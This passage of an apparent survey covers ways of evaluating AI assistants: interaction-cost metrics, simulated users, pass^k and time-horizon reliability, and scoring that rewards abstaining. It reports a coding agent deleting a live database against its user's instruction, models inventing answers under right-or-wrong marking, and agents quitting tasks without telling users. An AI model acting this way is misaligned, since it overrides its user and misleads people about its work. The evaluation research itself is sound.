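A pass rate treats a success after two messages and a success after fifty as equal. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, score each working session by

P = z(Q) − z(C)

where Q is the quality of the finished work and C is the cost of the interaction. The function z expresses each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for the task. A session whose result is one standard deviation better than average, at a cost half a standard deviation below average, scores 1.5. The cost is

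C = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

Agent tokens count for half because people read faster than they write.

The researchers applied this to 226 sessions of planning a trip, analysing tables, writing up related research and charting data. A language model graded the results, and its grades correlated reasonably well with human ones (0.68 and 0.74 in the two datasets). Among the travel plans with the top grade, token use ranged from 854 to 60,324, a 70-fold difference.

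Sessions with more interaction tended to produce better research write-ups (a correlation of 0.55) but worse charts (−0.48), so a benchmark that penalised every long conversation equally would misjudge some kinds of help. Users' ratings could not replace the calculation either. Only one of six ratings was reliably lower for sessions with more interaction when quality was equal, and people who made charts were more confident in their work when it had taken more interaction.

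In the most productive quarter of sessions, the agent asked probing questions in 44% of its turns, compared with 27% in the least productive quarter. Imai and colleagues conclude that agents should clarify early. However, agents asked about 1.8 such questions per session in both groups, and the share was higher in the productive sessions because they were shorter. To show that asking early helps, an experiment would have to vary when the agent asks questions.

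To rank models this way, a benchmark would need to fix the averages on a reference set. Otherwise, a model's score would change whenever new sessions were added. The formula also favours autonomy, because token counts leave out the user's effort in checking the result. A system that turns one short instruction into good work has almost no interaction cost, even if the user then spends an afternoon checking it. If the person is meant to learn or stay in control, Q has to include that aim.

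### A weaker model in the person's place

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tests assistance without human participants. An assistant model writes guidance for a less capable worker model, which produces the finished work. The worker model stays the same, so differences in the results come from the guidance. In a separate automation test, the assistant does the work itself. The benchmark covers seven realistic work tasks, and a panel of language models compares pairs of outputs without being told which system produced them. The researchers repeated everything ten times.

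Models' rankings as assistants and as automators were only modestly correlated. On five of the seven tasks, the best automator was not the best assistant. On three tasks, the worker did better alone than with guidance from any assistant, and only one model's guidance was better than none on average.

This is evidence that doing a task and helping with it are separable skills, at least when the AI is helping another model, but it is weaker evidence about people. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI usually do better than people alone, whereas most of the guidance here made the worker model do worse. The settings differ, but the contrast suggests that a weak model may use advice badly in ways a person would not. People can use their knowledge of their work to reject bad suggestions, though fatigue or pride may also lead them to reject good ones.

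Guidance can also turn into automation. If an assistant writes out the finished work and tells the worker to copy it, the AI that is best at doing the work alone should score highest. The benchmark therefore needs a rule against supplying the answer or a limit on the guidance's length. Even so, the method is a cheap way to discard poor assistants before recruiting anyone.

### A simulated user with a script

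Benchmarks can use a weak worker model to represent a person's ability, or a simulated user to represent their side of the conversation. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) uses a simulated user to test agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Each of its 101 tasks has two versions. In one, the agent gets the full specification and works alone. In the other, it starts with an incomplete request, and the simulated user supplies the rest in pieces, changes requirements and decides whether to authorise risky actions.

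The language model GLM-5.3 plays the user. Its script has about 16 pieces of information to release and six planned interventions, such as asking the agent to bundle files, some of which are sensitive. GLM-5.3 chooses when to make each intervention but must use the scripted wording. A program checks whether the task succeeded, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, grades the agent's conduct against a checklist.

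The collaboration score S builds up in steps. An agent passes a scenario within a task only if it meets every applicable item on the checklist. The scenario then counts as 1 if the agent passed it in at least 75% of the tasks where it arose, and as 0 otherwise. Averages of these results give scores for five qualities: how understandable the agent's work is, how well users can steer it, how it recovers from failures, how honestly it reports risks and limits, and how safely it acts. S is the average of the five. The joint score is

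J = R × S

where R is the share of tasks completed with the simulated user. Multiplying them prevents an agent from making up for poor collaboration by finishing more tasks, so this score is harder for a purely autonomous system to win than a pass rate.

Liu and colleagues tested 11 models in each of three scaffolds. The best joint score was 37.6%, from Claude Opus 5. In the Codex scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second when working alone, with 58.5%, but eighth on the joint score, with 8.5%. In the Claude Code scaffold, 91% of the successful runs with a user failed at least one collaboration check. Agents followed new requirements in 98.8% of cases, but kept to earlier constraints in only 54.4% and handled conflicting instructions properly in only 29.3%.

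Average task success in Claude Code was 47.4% when the agent worked alone and 46.8% when it worked with a simulated user. The comparison measures how well agents cope when instructions arrive gradually. It does not measure synergy, because the simulated user contributes no skill and knows only the specification, which the agent working alone had from the start.

The collaboration scores depend heavily on the scaffold. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 53.5% in Claude Code and 14.6% in another scaffold, Terminus-2, although it completed similar shares of the tasks. The 75% cut-off may exaggerate such differences, because a small change in conduct can turn a 1 into a 0. The models that play the user and judge the results are also among those tested. GLM-5.3 gained no visible advantage, with an average joint score of 9.6%, but the top model comes from the same developer as the judge. A second judge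 from another company would help to rule out favouritism. A developer could also train a model on the 51 published scenario types without making it easier to work with elsewhere.

### How simulated users differ from people

Liu and colleagues check that the simulator follows its script, but real users might not behave as scripted. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how real and simulated users differ on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Normally a language model plays the customer. They gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

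The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models made easier customers than people did. They gave more information at once and complained less when something went wrong. The figures for GPT-4o show how different its messages were:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
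| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

For each feature of this kind, Zhou and colleagues calculate a similarity score,

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. GPT-4o scores about 48 out of 100 for politeness. Their overall index averages six parts: four for behaviour, one for whether the agent succeeds equally often with simulated and real users on tasks of similar difficulty, and one for whether the two give similar ratings afterwards. The best simulator reached 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another reached 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, a prompt that told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave made some features more realistic but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

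Real participants also exposed a fault in τ-bench's automatic scoring that better simulated users would not fix. They said that 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures were successes, and that a third of those it had marked as successes were failures or only partial successes.

If simulated users inflated every agent's score equally, the ranking of agents would stay the same. The main comparison used only one agent, so it cannot show whether they do. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt it. The study compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately hard tasks and too bad on the hardest. Changing the model that played the user changed the success rate by up to nine points. Simulated users were the poorest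 match for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a benchmark that relies on them could miss an assistant's failures with those speakers.

The problem extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing, and also found a large gap in behaviour. As a first step towards narrowing it, the paper proposes combining pairs of simulators whose behaviour differs in complementary ways.

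Training simulated users on real conversations helps somewhat. Chang and colleagues did this with their participants' chats and tested the simulator on new questions. The correlation between simulated and real team accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. But Llama's accuracy working alone already had a correlation of 0.61 with its accuracy with users, so simulation added little for that model. The test also used the same two chatbots as the training data, whereas a benchmark needs a simulator that stays realistic with new models.

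Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every domain. The evaluator should report whether the ranking of the assistants stays the same. This is probably the most practical design, but the human part has to be large enough. A few hundred attempts per assistant can confirm that one is much better than another, but can't show which of two is better when they differ by a few points.

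## Measuring reliability at high success rates

Reliability is easier to measure than how much a system helps people, because the evaluator only has to run the system again, without recruiting participants. It still matters a great deal to users. If an assistant gets one answer in ten wrong and gives no sign of which, its user has to check every answer.

An average success rate does not show whether users are in that position. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of the runs on a benchmark. Agent A always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while agent B has a 90% chance of success on every task. People who use A can learn which tasks to keep for themselves, but people who use B cannot, because any task may go wrong. Retrying helps with B, but only if the user can recognise a failure.

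### Success on every run

Evaluators can compare systems' reliability with pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds on all k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. Benchmarks meant to measure the most a model can do often report pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 90% | 99.99% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 65.6% |
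| pass^10 | 90% | 34.9% |

To estimate pass^k, the evaluator runs each task n times, where n is at least k. If c of those runs succeed, the usual estimate for the task, as Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, sets out, is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds on 9 of 10 runs has an estimated pass^4 of 126/210, or 60%. Raising 0.9 to the fourth power gives 65.6%, but that shortcut produces estimates that are too high on average.

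Real agents fall between A and B. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets. Zhao also cites an analysis of the same data that estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If agents behaved like A, the two lengths would be the same.

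A developer can raise pass^k without making the system more dependable. If agent B stored its first answer to each task and repeated it, its pass^4 would rise from 65.6% to 90%, but a user who worded the request differently would gain nothing. Evaluators should therefore vary the wording between runs. They should also decide in advance how to treat runs that crash. Leaving crashes out is reasonable when the evaluator's equipment caused them, but when success rates are near 99.9%, that decision can determine the result.

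Percentages make improvements near the top look small. An increase from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point, yet it removes nine failures in ten. The nines scale corrects for this by scoring a success rate p as

−log10(1 − p)

so that 90% scores 1, 99% scores 2 and 99.9% scores 3. METR discussed the scale in a July 2026 note on measures of capability, which points out that going from 95% to 100% can be far more valuable than going from 40% to 45%. In nines, an increase from 40% to 45% adds only 0.04, while one from 95% to 99% adds 0.7. A perfect record scores infinity however short it is, so a score in nines means little without the number of runs.

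### Time horizons above 50%

Few people would rely on an agent that fails half the time, so a 50% time horizon is a poor guide to the work they could safely give it. METR's 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, and METR had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. To estimate horizons at higher success rates, researchers have to make an assumption about how success falls as tasks get longer.

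Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest assumption, a constant failure rate. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes counted in human working time. Its 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 10-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 10-hour task, a 25% chance at 20 hours and a 12.5% chance at 30. The horizon at any success rate p is

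T(p) = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. For the 10-hour agent, this gives about 3.2 hours at 80%, 9 minutes at 99% and 52 seconds at 99.9%. Each further nine divides the horizon by about ten. At the rate of progress METR had measured by early 2025, when horizons doubled every seven months, Ord calculated that each further nine would take about two more years.

The assumption has a plausible explanation. A long task may consist of many smaller ones, and an agent that cannot recover from its mistakes fails the whole task if it fails any part. Ord found that the constant-rate curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two, though he did not test the fit formally. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the constant-rate curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15. The curve fitted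 human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time.

The model also predicts poorly for a more recent system. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. METR's curve puts the 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. Other reasonable curves can double that figure, but it is still well short of the prediction.

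Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here S(t) is the chance of succeeding on a task of length t, and s sets the overall scale. When κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. When κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

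The choice of curve has a huge effect at high success rates. The table shows what three curves imply for an agent with a 10-hour horizon. The last column uses METR's logistic curve with its steepness set to 1, as in the worked example at the start of the report.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, steepness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
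| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 36 seconds |

The data cannot show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is right. Hamilton compared them on 14 models, and each curve fitted seven of the models better. But Ord reports that when both are fitted to METR's data, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. Hamilton estimates that telling the two apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

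The finding that failure rates fall during a task is now in doubt, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 62% on two-hour tasks and 52% on four-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, success would have dropped from 62% to 38%, so the failure rate appears to fall, although it is constant within every task.

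Zhao proves that no horizon curve of METR's kind, however precise, can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs can help, because strong agreement between runs of the same task is a sign that the tasks differ. When Zhao used repeated runs to re-examine METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate, and the runs pointed to a rising one for the five leading models in the older dataset. That result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and in the newer dataset it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making long series of decisions, also found that failures accelerate, with success collapsing in as few as sixteen steps in one test.

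METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to the one at 50% and 80%. It may be right about how fast these horizons grow, but estimates of their length could still be wrong by a factor of twenty. An evaluator who needs to know whether an agent is 99% reliable at a particular kind of work should run it many times on that work rather than extrapolate from its 50% horizon.

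### How many runs it takes

The higher an agent's success rate, the more runs an evaluator needs to verify it. If an agent fails at a true rate f, the chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Thirty runs without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. Showing that an agent is at least 99.9% reliable takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs if one fails.

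A METR time-horizon evaluation involves roughly 1,000 runs. Even if every run succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%. Because the agent attempts each task several times, the runs also provide less evidence about new tasks than 1,000 separate tasks would. Comparing two very reliable systems takes even more runs, about 47,000 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 99.9% and 99.95%.

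More runs do not help if the tasks are faulty. If 1% of the answer keys are wrong, an agent that is always right scores 99%, and the benchmark cannot measure reliability above that level. Many benchmarks have much higher error rates. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Faulty tasks barely affect a comparison between models that score 40% and 60%, but at the top of the scale they may account for most of the remaining failures, so somebody has to read each failure before counting it.

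Horizons also depend on human task times, which are uncertain. METR's Alexander Barry estimated in March 2026 that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. If a task recorded as 15 minutes really takes an hour, an agent's failures on it count as failures on a short, easy task, which lowers the 80% horizon. Barry's rough correction would raise that horizon by about 20%, though he could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

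Barry also found that real failures on easy tasks can raise the headline 50% horizon. He changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's curve has a single steepness, so a few failures on easy tasks flatten all of it and push the 50% point towards longer tasks. An agent that stopped failing easy tasks could therefore appear to have become less capable.

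### Twelve measures of reliability

Even a precise success rate leaves out much of what users mean by reliable. In 2024, New York City's chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. The next year, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it not to make such changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to define twelve measures of reliability in four groups. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

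| Group | What it measures | How the evaluator computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes; types of action; order of actions; use of resources | Run each task several times and compare the runs |
| Robustness | Tool failures; changes to the environment; rewording of the request | Divide accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its results |
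| Safety | Compliance with rules; severity of violations | Have a language model look for violations and grade the harm |

In the predictability group, calibration measures whether an agent that claims 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. It is computed as the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. An agent that is 90% confident about everything may be well calibrated, but its confidence cannot help anyone find the errors. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and is calculated here as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome.

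Outcome consistency is meant to be independent of accuracy. For each task, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the results' variance to the maximum variance possible at that task's success rate. When results are only pass or fail, any disagreement between runs produces the same low value, whether the agent succeeds four times in five or two in five. The measure therefore works much like a count of the tasks on which all runs agree. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score, so anyone who publishes this score should report accuracy next to it.

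The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that obeys the rules 99% of the time and causes the worst possible harm in the remaining 1% would still score 0.99 for safety.

They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test described above. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent did every task five times, and repeated the tasks with reworded requests, with simulated tool failures and with changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

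Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat their successes, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures and changed formats well, but many did worse when somebody reworded the request. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but mostly got worse on GAIA.

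These results support measuring reliability separately, though the comparison with accuracy is not quite like-for-like because robustness to faults was already near its maximum and had little room to rise. The sample on one benchmark was only 26 tasks, and each benchmark used a single scaffold. The most important limitation is that the newest models in the study are about a year old.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

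A test from November 2026 shows that current models still have a gap between average success and consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers correctly across repeated runs and across the variants, so a stored answer to one question is not enough.

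On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the test required consistency, they passed an average of 85.8% of question families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, though they could solve every family at least some of the time. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less on visual perception than on text.

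The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd. As with CentaurEval's programming tasks, this selection may favour newer models. The exam can expose unreliable models, but it is too small to show that a model is 99% reliable. By the 3/n rule, a model that passed all 136 families could still fail about 2% of similar ones.

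### Whether reliability keeps people involved

None of these tests includes a person, and a more reliable system is also easier to leave unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues observe that the need for reliability depends on the use. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant if somebody reviews each result, since an inconsistent suggestion is then merely annoying, but it is unacceptable if nobody reviews its work. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99.9% is therefore worth most to a company that wants to remove the reviewer.

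Higher reliability also makes the reviewer's job harder to justify. If each check takes two minutes, a reviewer finds an error about every 20 minutes when the agent is 90% reliable, and about every 33 hours when it is 99.9% reliable. Few people would stay attentive for that long, and few employers would pay them to. A metric that rewards only a higher success rate, even one as strict as pass^k, therefore gives developers no reason to keep a person in charge.

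Supervisors benefit when an agent's failures are predictable, whether or not they are rare. Suppose two agents each fail on 50 of 1,000 cases. The first reports low confidence on 100 cases, which include 45 of its failures, so a supervisor who checks those 100 will find 90% of the errors. The second agent's confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, so its supervisor would have to check about 900 cases to find as many.

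This reply justifies rewarding discrimination in particular. The results on GAIA suggest that greater accuracy does not always bring better discrimination, so discrimination needs its own score. But discrimination does not guarantee supervision, since the first agent's supervisor would probably stop checking the other 900 cases and miss the five errors among them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious an error would be. Rabanser and colleagues also did not test whether real supervisors would use an agent's confidence well.

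A metric meant to favour assistance should require a minimum level of consistency and rank the systems that meet it by how well they show people where to look. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a similar minimum, with agents having to reach set scores for consistency and safety before an organisation moves them from a trial into regular use. The minimum should depend on the harm a failure could do, and it need not be 99.9% where a person can easily catch and correct mistakes.

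## Scoring systems for knowing when not to answer

An AI system that can tell which of its answers are doubtful can hold them back and instead say that it does not know, ask the user a question, or hand the case to a person. Each option leaves part of the work to somebody else, and most benchmarks score all three as failures.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess is worth 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such marking, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this marking. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting ignorance,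 though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains invented details.

The same scoring can also enter training, because developers train models on some benchmarks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When developers train a model by trial and error on these problems, any reply without the expected number earns zero, so the model learns to produce a number every time.

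Better models will guess less often, but there will always be questions they can't answer. Kalai and colleagues show that after the first stage of training, on a large body of text, a model tends to make up answers about facts that follow no pattern and rarely appear in the text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

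### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to put a confidence threshold t in the question itself. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

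Take two made-up models and 100 questions. Model A answers everything, and model B leaves 40 questions blank.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100 | 60 |
| Right | 70 | 57 |
| Wrong | 30 | 3 |
| Plain accuracy | 70% | 57% |
| Score at t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | 40 | 54 |
| Score at t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | −20 | 48 |
| Score at t = 0.9 (penalty 9) | −200 | 30 |

A ranks first on plain accuracy, but B ranks first under all three penalties. B may know no more than A. If A also got 57 of the 60 questions B answered right, it got 13 of the other 40 right, or 32.5%. Those 40 answers are worth giving if the threshold is below 32.5% and do harm if it is higher.

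Examiners have long used such penalties. India's engineering entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering, because how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty. They want developers to add these penalties to the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, because even a good separate test of hallucination is easily outweighed by all the others.

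Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also withheld some right answers, so every model's accuracy fell, with Gemini 3 Pro dropping from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. Under a stated rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 0.46 to 0.55.

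Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. GPT-5 scored 0.05 when evaluators applied a one-point penalty without mentioning it, and 0.18 when the prompt explained the marking. However, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks how many people a lift can carry expects more care than someone who asks what an acronym means, but will not express that as a number. A model could do well on the benchmark by being careful only when a prompt mentions the marking. Evaluators should therefore include some questions where only the context indicates how serious a mistake would be.

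### Risk-coverage curves

The table compares A and B at three thresholds, but a buyer may need a fourth. A risk-coverage curve covers them all. The evaluator collects an answer and a confidence level for every case, then sorts the cases from most to least confident. For each level of coverage c, the risk is

r(c) = wrong answers among the most confident share c ÷ number of cases in that share

If A and B are the same model with different thresholds for answering, they are two points on one curve, with 5% risk at 60% coverage and 30% risk at full coverage. A better model keeps risk low at higher coverage. Evaluators can summarise the curve by the area beneath it, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage, or by the largest coverage that keeps risk under a limit. The second figure is easier to act on, because a clinic that tolerates a 5% error rate could let the model in this example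 handle 60% of its cases.

The left end of the curve is uncertain because it is based on few cases. Three errors in 60 answers is an error rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 14%. The clinic would need many more test cases before relying on the 5% figure.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidence levels. A model that halved all its confidence levels would have the same curve, but would abstain far too often when given a threshold of 75%. Penalised scoring with a stated threshold therefore also tests calibration, which the curve does not measure.

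C. K. Chow worked out the underlying rule in 1957 and 1970, in research on machine recognition of characters and other patterns. Under this rule, a system rejects a case when its best guess is less probable than a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks, with a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate below a set limit with high probability.

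### Current scores when mistakes cost points

The best-known current benchmark that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, which the model has to answer from memory. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt does not state that threshold. An example prompt in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tells the model only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer.

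Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This ranking apparently predates the addition of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, so there is little sign that developers have trained on the public set.

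Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right and only 5% wrong. If the same answers were scored with a penalty of 3 for each wrong one, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 close to zero. The comparison is slightly unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have declined to answer more questions if the prompt had mentioned the penalty. Users who most need to avoid errors would choose differently from users who want as many right answers as possible.

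### Questions that have no answer

AA-Omniscience questions all have answers, and a model abstains when it doesn't know them. People also ask questions that nobody could answer as worded. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark contains 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some of which lack a necessary detail, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The researchers made some of these by deleting the information before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems.

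The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. In two comparisons between a reasoning model and the ordinary model it came from, training the model to reason step by step lowered recall by 24% on average. Recall fell even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training raises accuracy. The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt, but the final answer was still definite and sometimes relied on a detail the model had made up.

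Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this kind of training worsens abstention because it rewards answers that a program can check. The developers of one model family released a copy after each training stage, and abstention got worse at the stage that introduced such rewards. A prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both reasoning models and ordinary ones.

These models are old, but later work reached similar conclusions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six pairs of models and found that the reasoning versions were still weaker at abstaining, relative to how well they answered. As its title indicates, rewarding efficient reasoning can reduce the problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models pictures with instructions for a robot. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the object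 was missing from the scene, but in only 2.6% when the instruction could have meant more than one object. Models in the GPT 5.4 family abstained less when they used more reasoning effort.

### Asking before acting

When an instruction is ambiguous, the most useful way to abstain is usually to ask a question. An evaluator cannot just count questions, because an agent that questioned every request would get a perfect score. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask, reports that its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and proceeding on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods with similar asking rates differed considerably in how often they chose correctly. *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, also lowers the score for redundant questions, on the grounds that one precise question helps a user more than ten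 vague ones.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) measures how well models ask questions separately from how well they use the answers. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each get 100 software projects with incomplete requirements and can question a simulated client before they start. One score measures how much of the missing information they obtain, and another measures whether the finished software passes its tests. GPT-5.6 Luna is one of the nine models and also plays the client and judges the results, so the benchmark needs the same check for favouritism as REALCLI.

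The scaffold, the program around a model, can affect how often an agent asks for clarification as much as the model does. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on maintenance work with unclear instructions, such as a request to delete a failed workspace when there are several. It found that Codex-5.1-mini asked the user in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's scaffold but in only 10.5% in another scaffold, OpenCode. In OpenCode it often stopped after a trial run, leaving the task unfinished without telling the user what information it needed. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's scaffold gives the agent an explicit tool for asking questions. If they are right, a developer could raise this score by adding such a tool, and users would benefit.

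### Winning by answering too little

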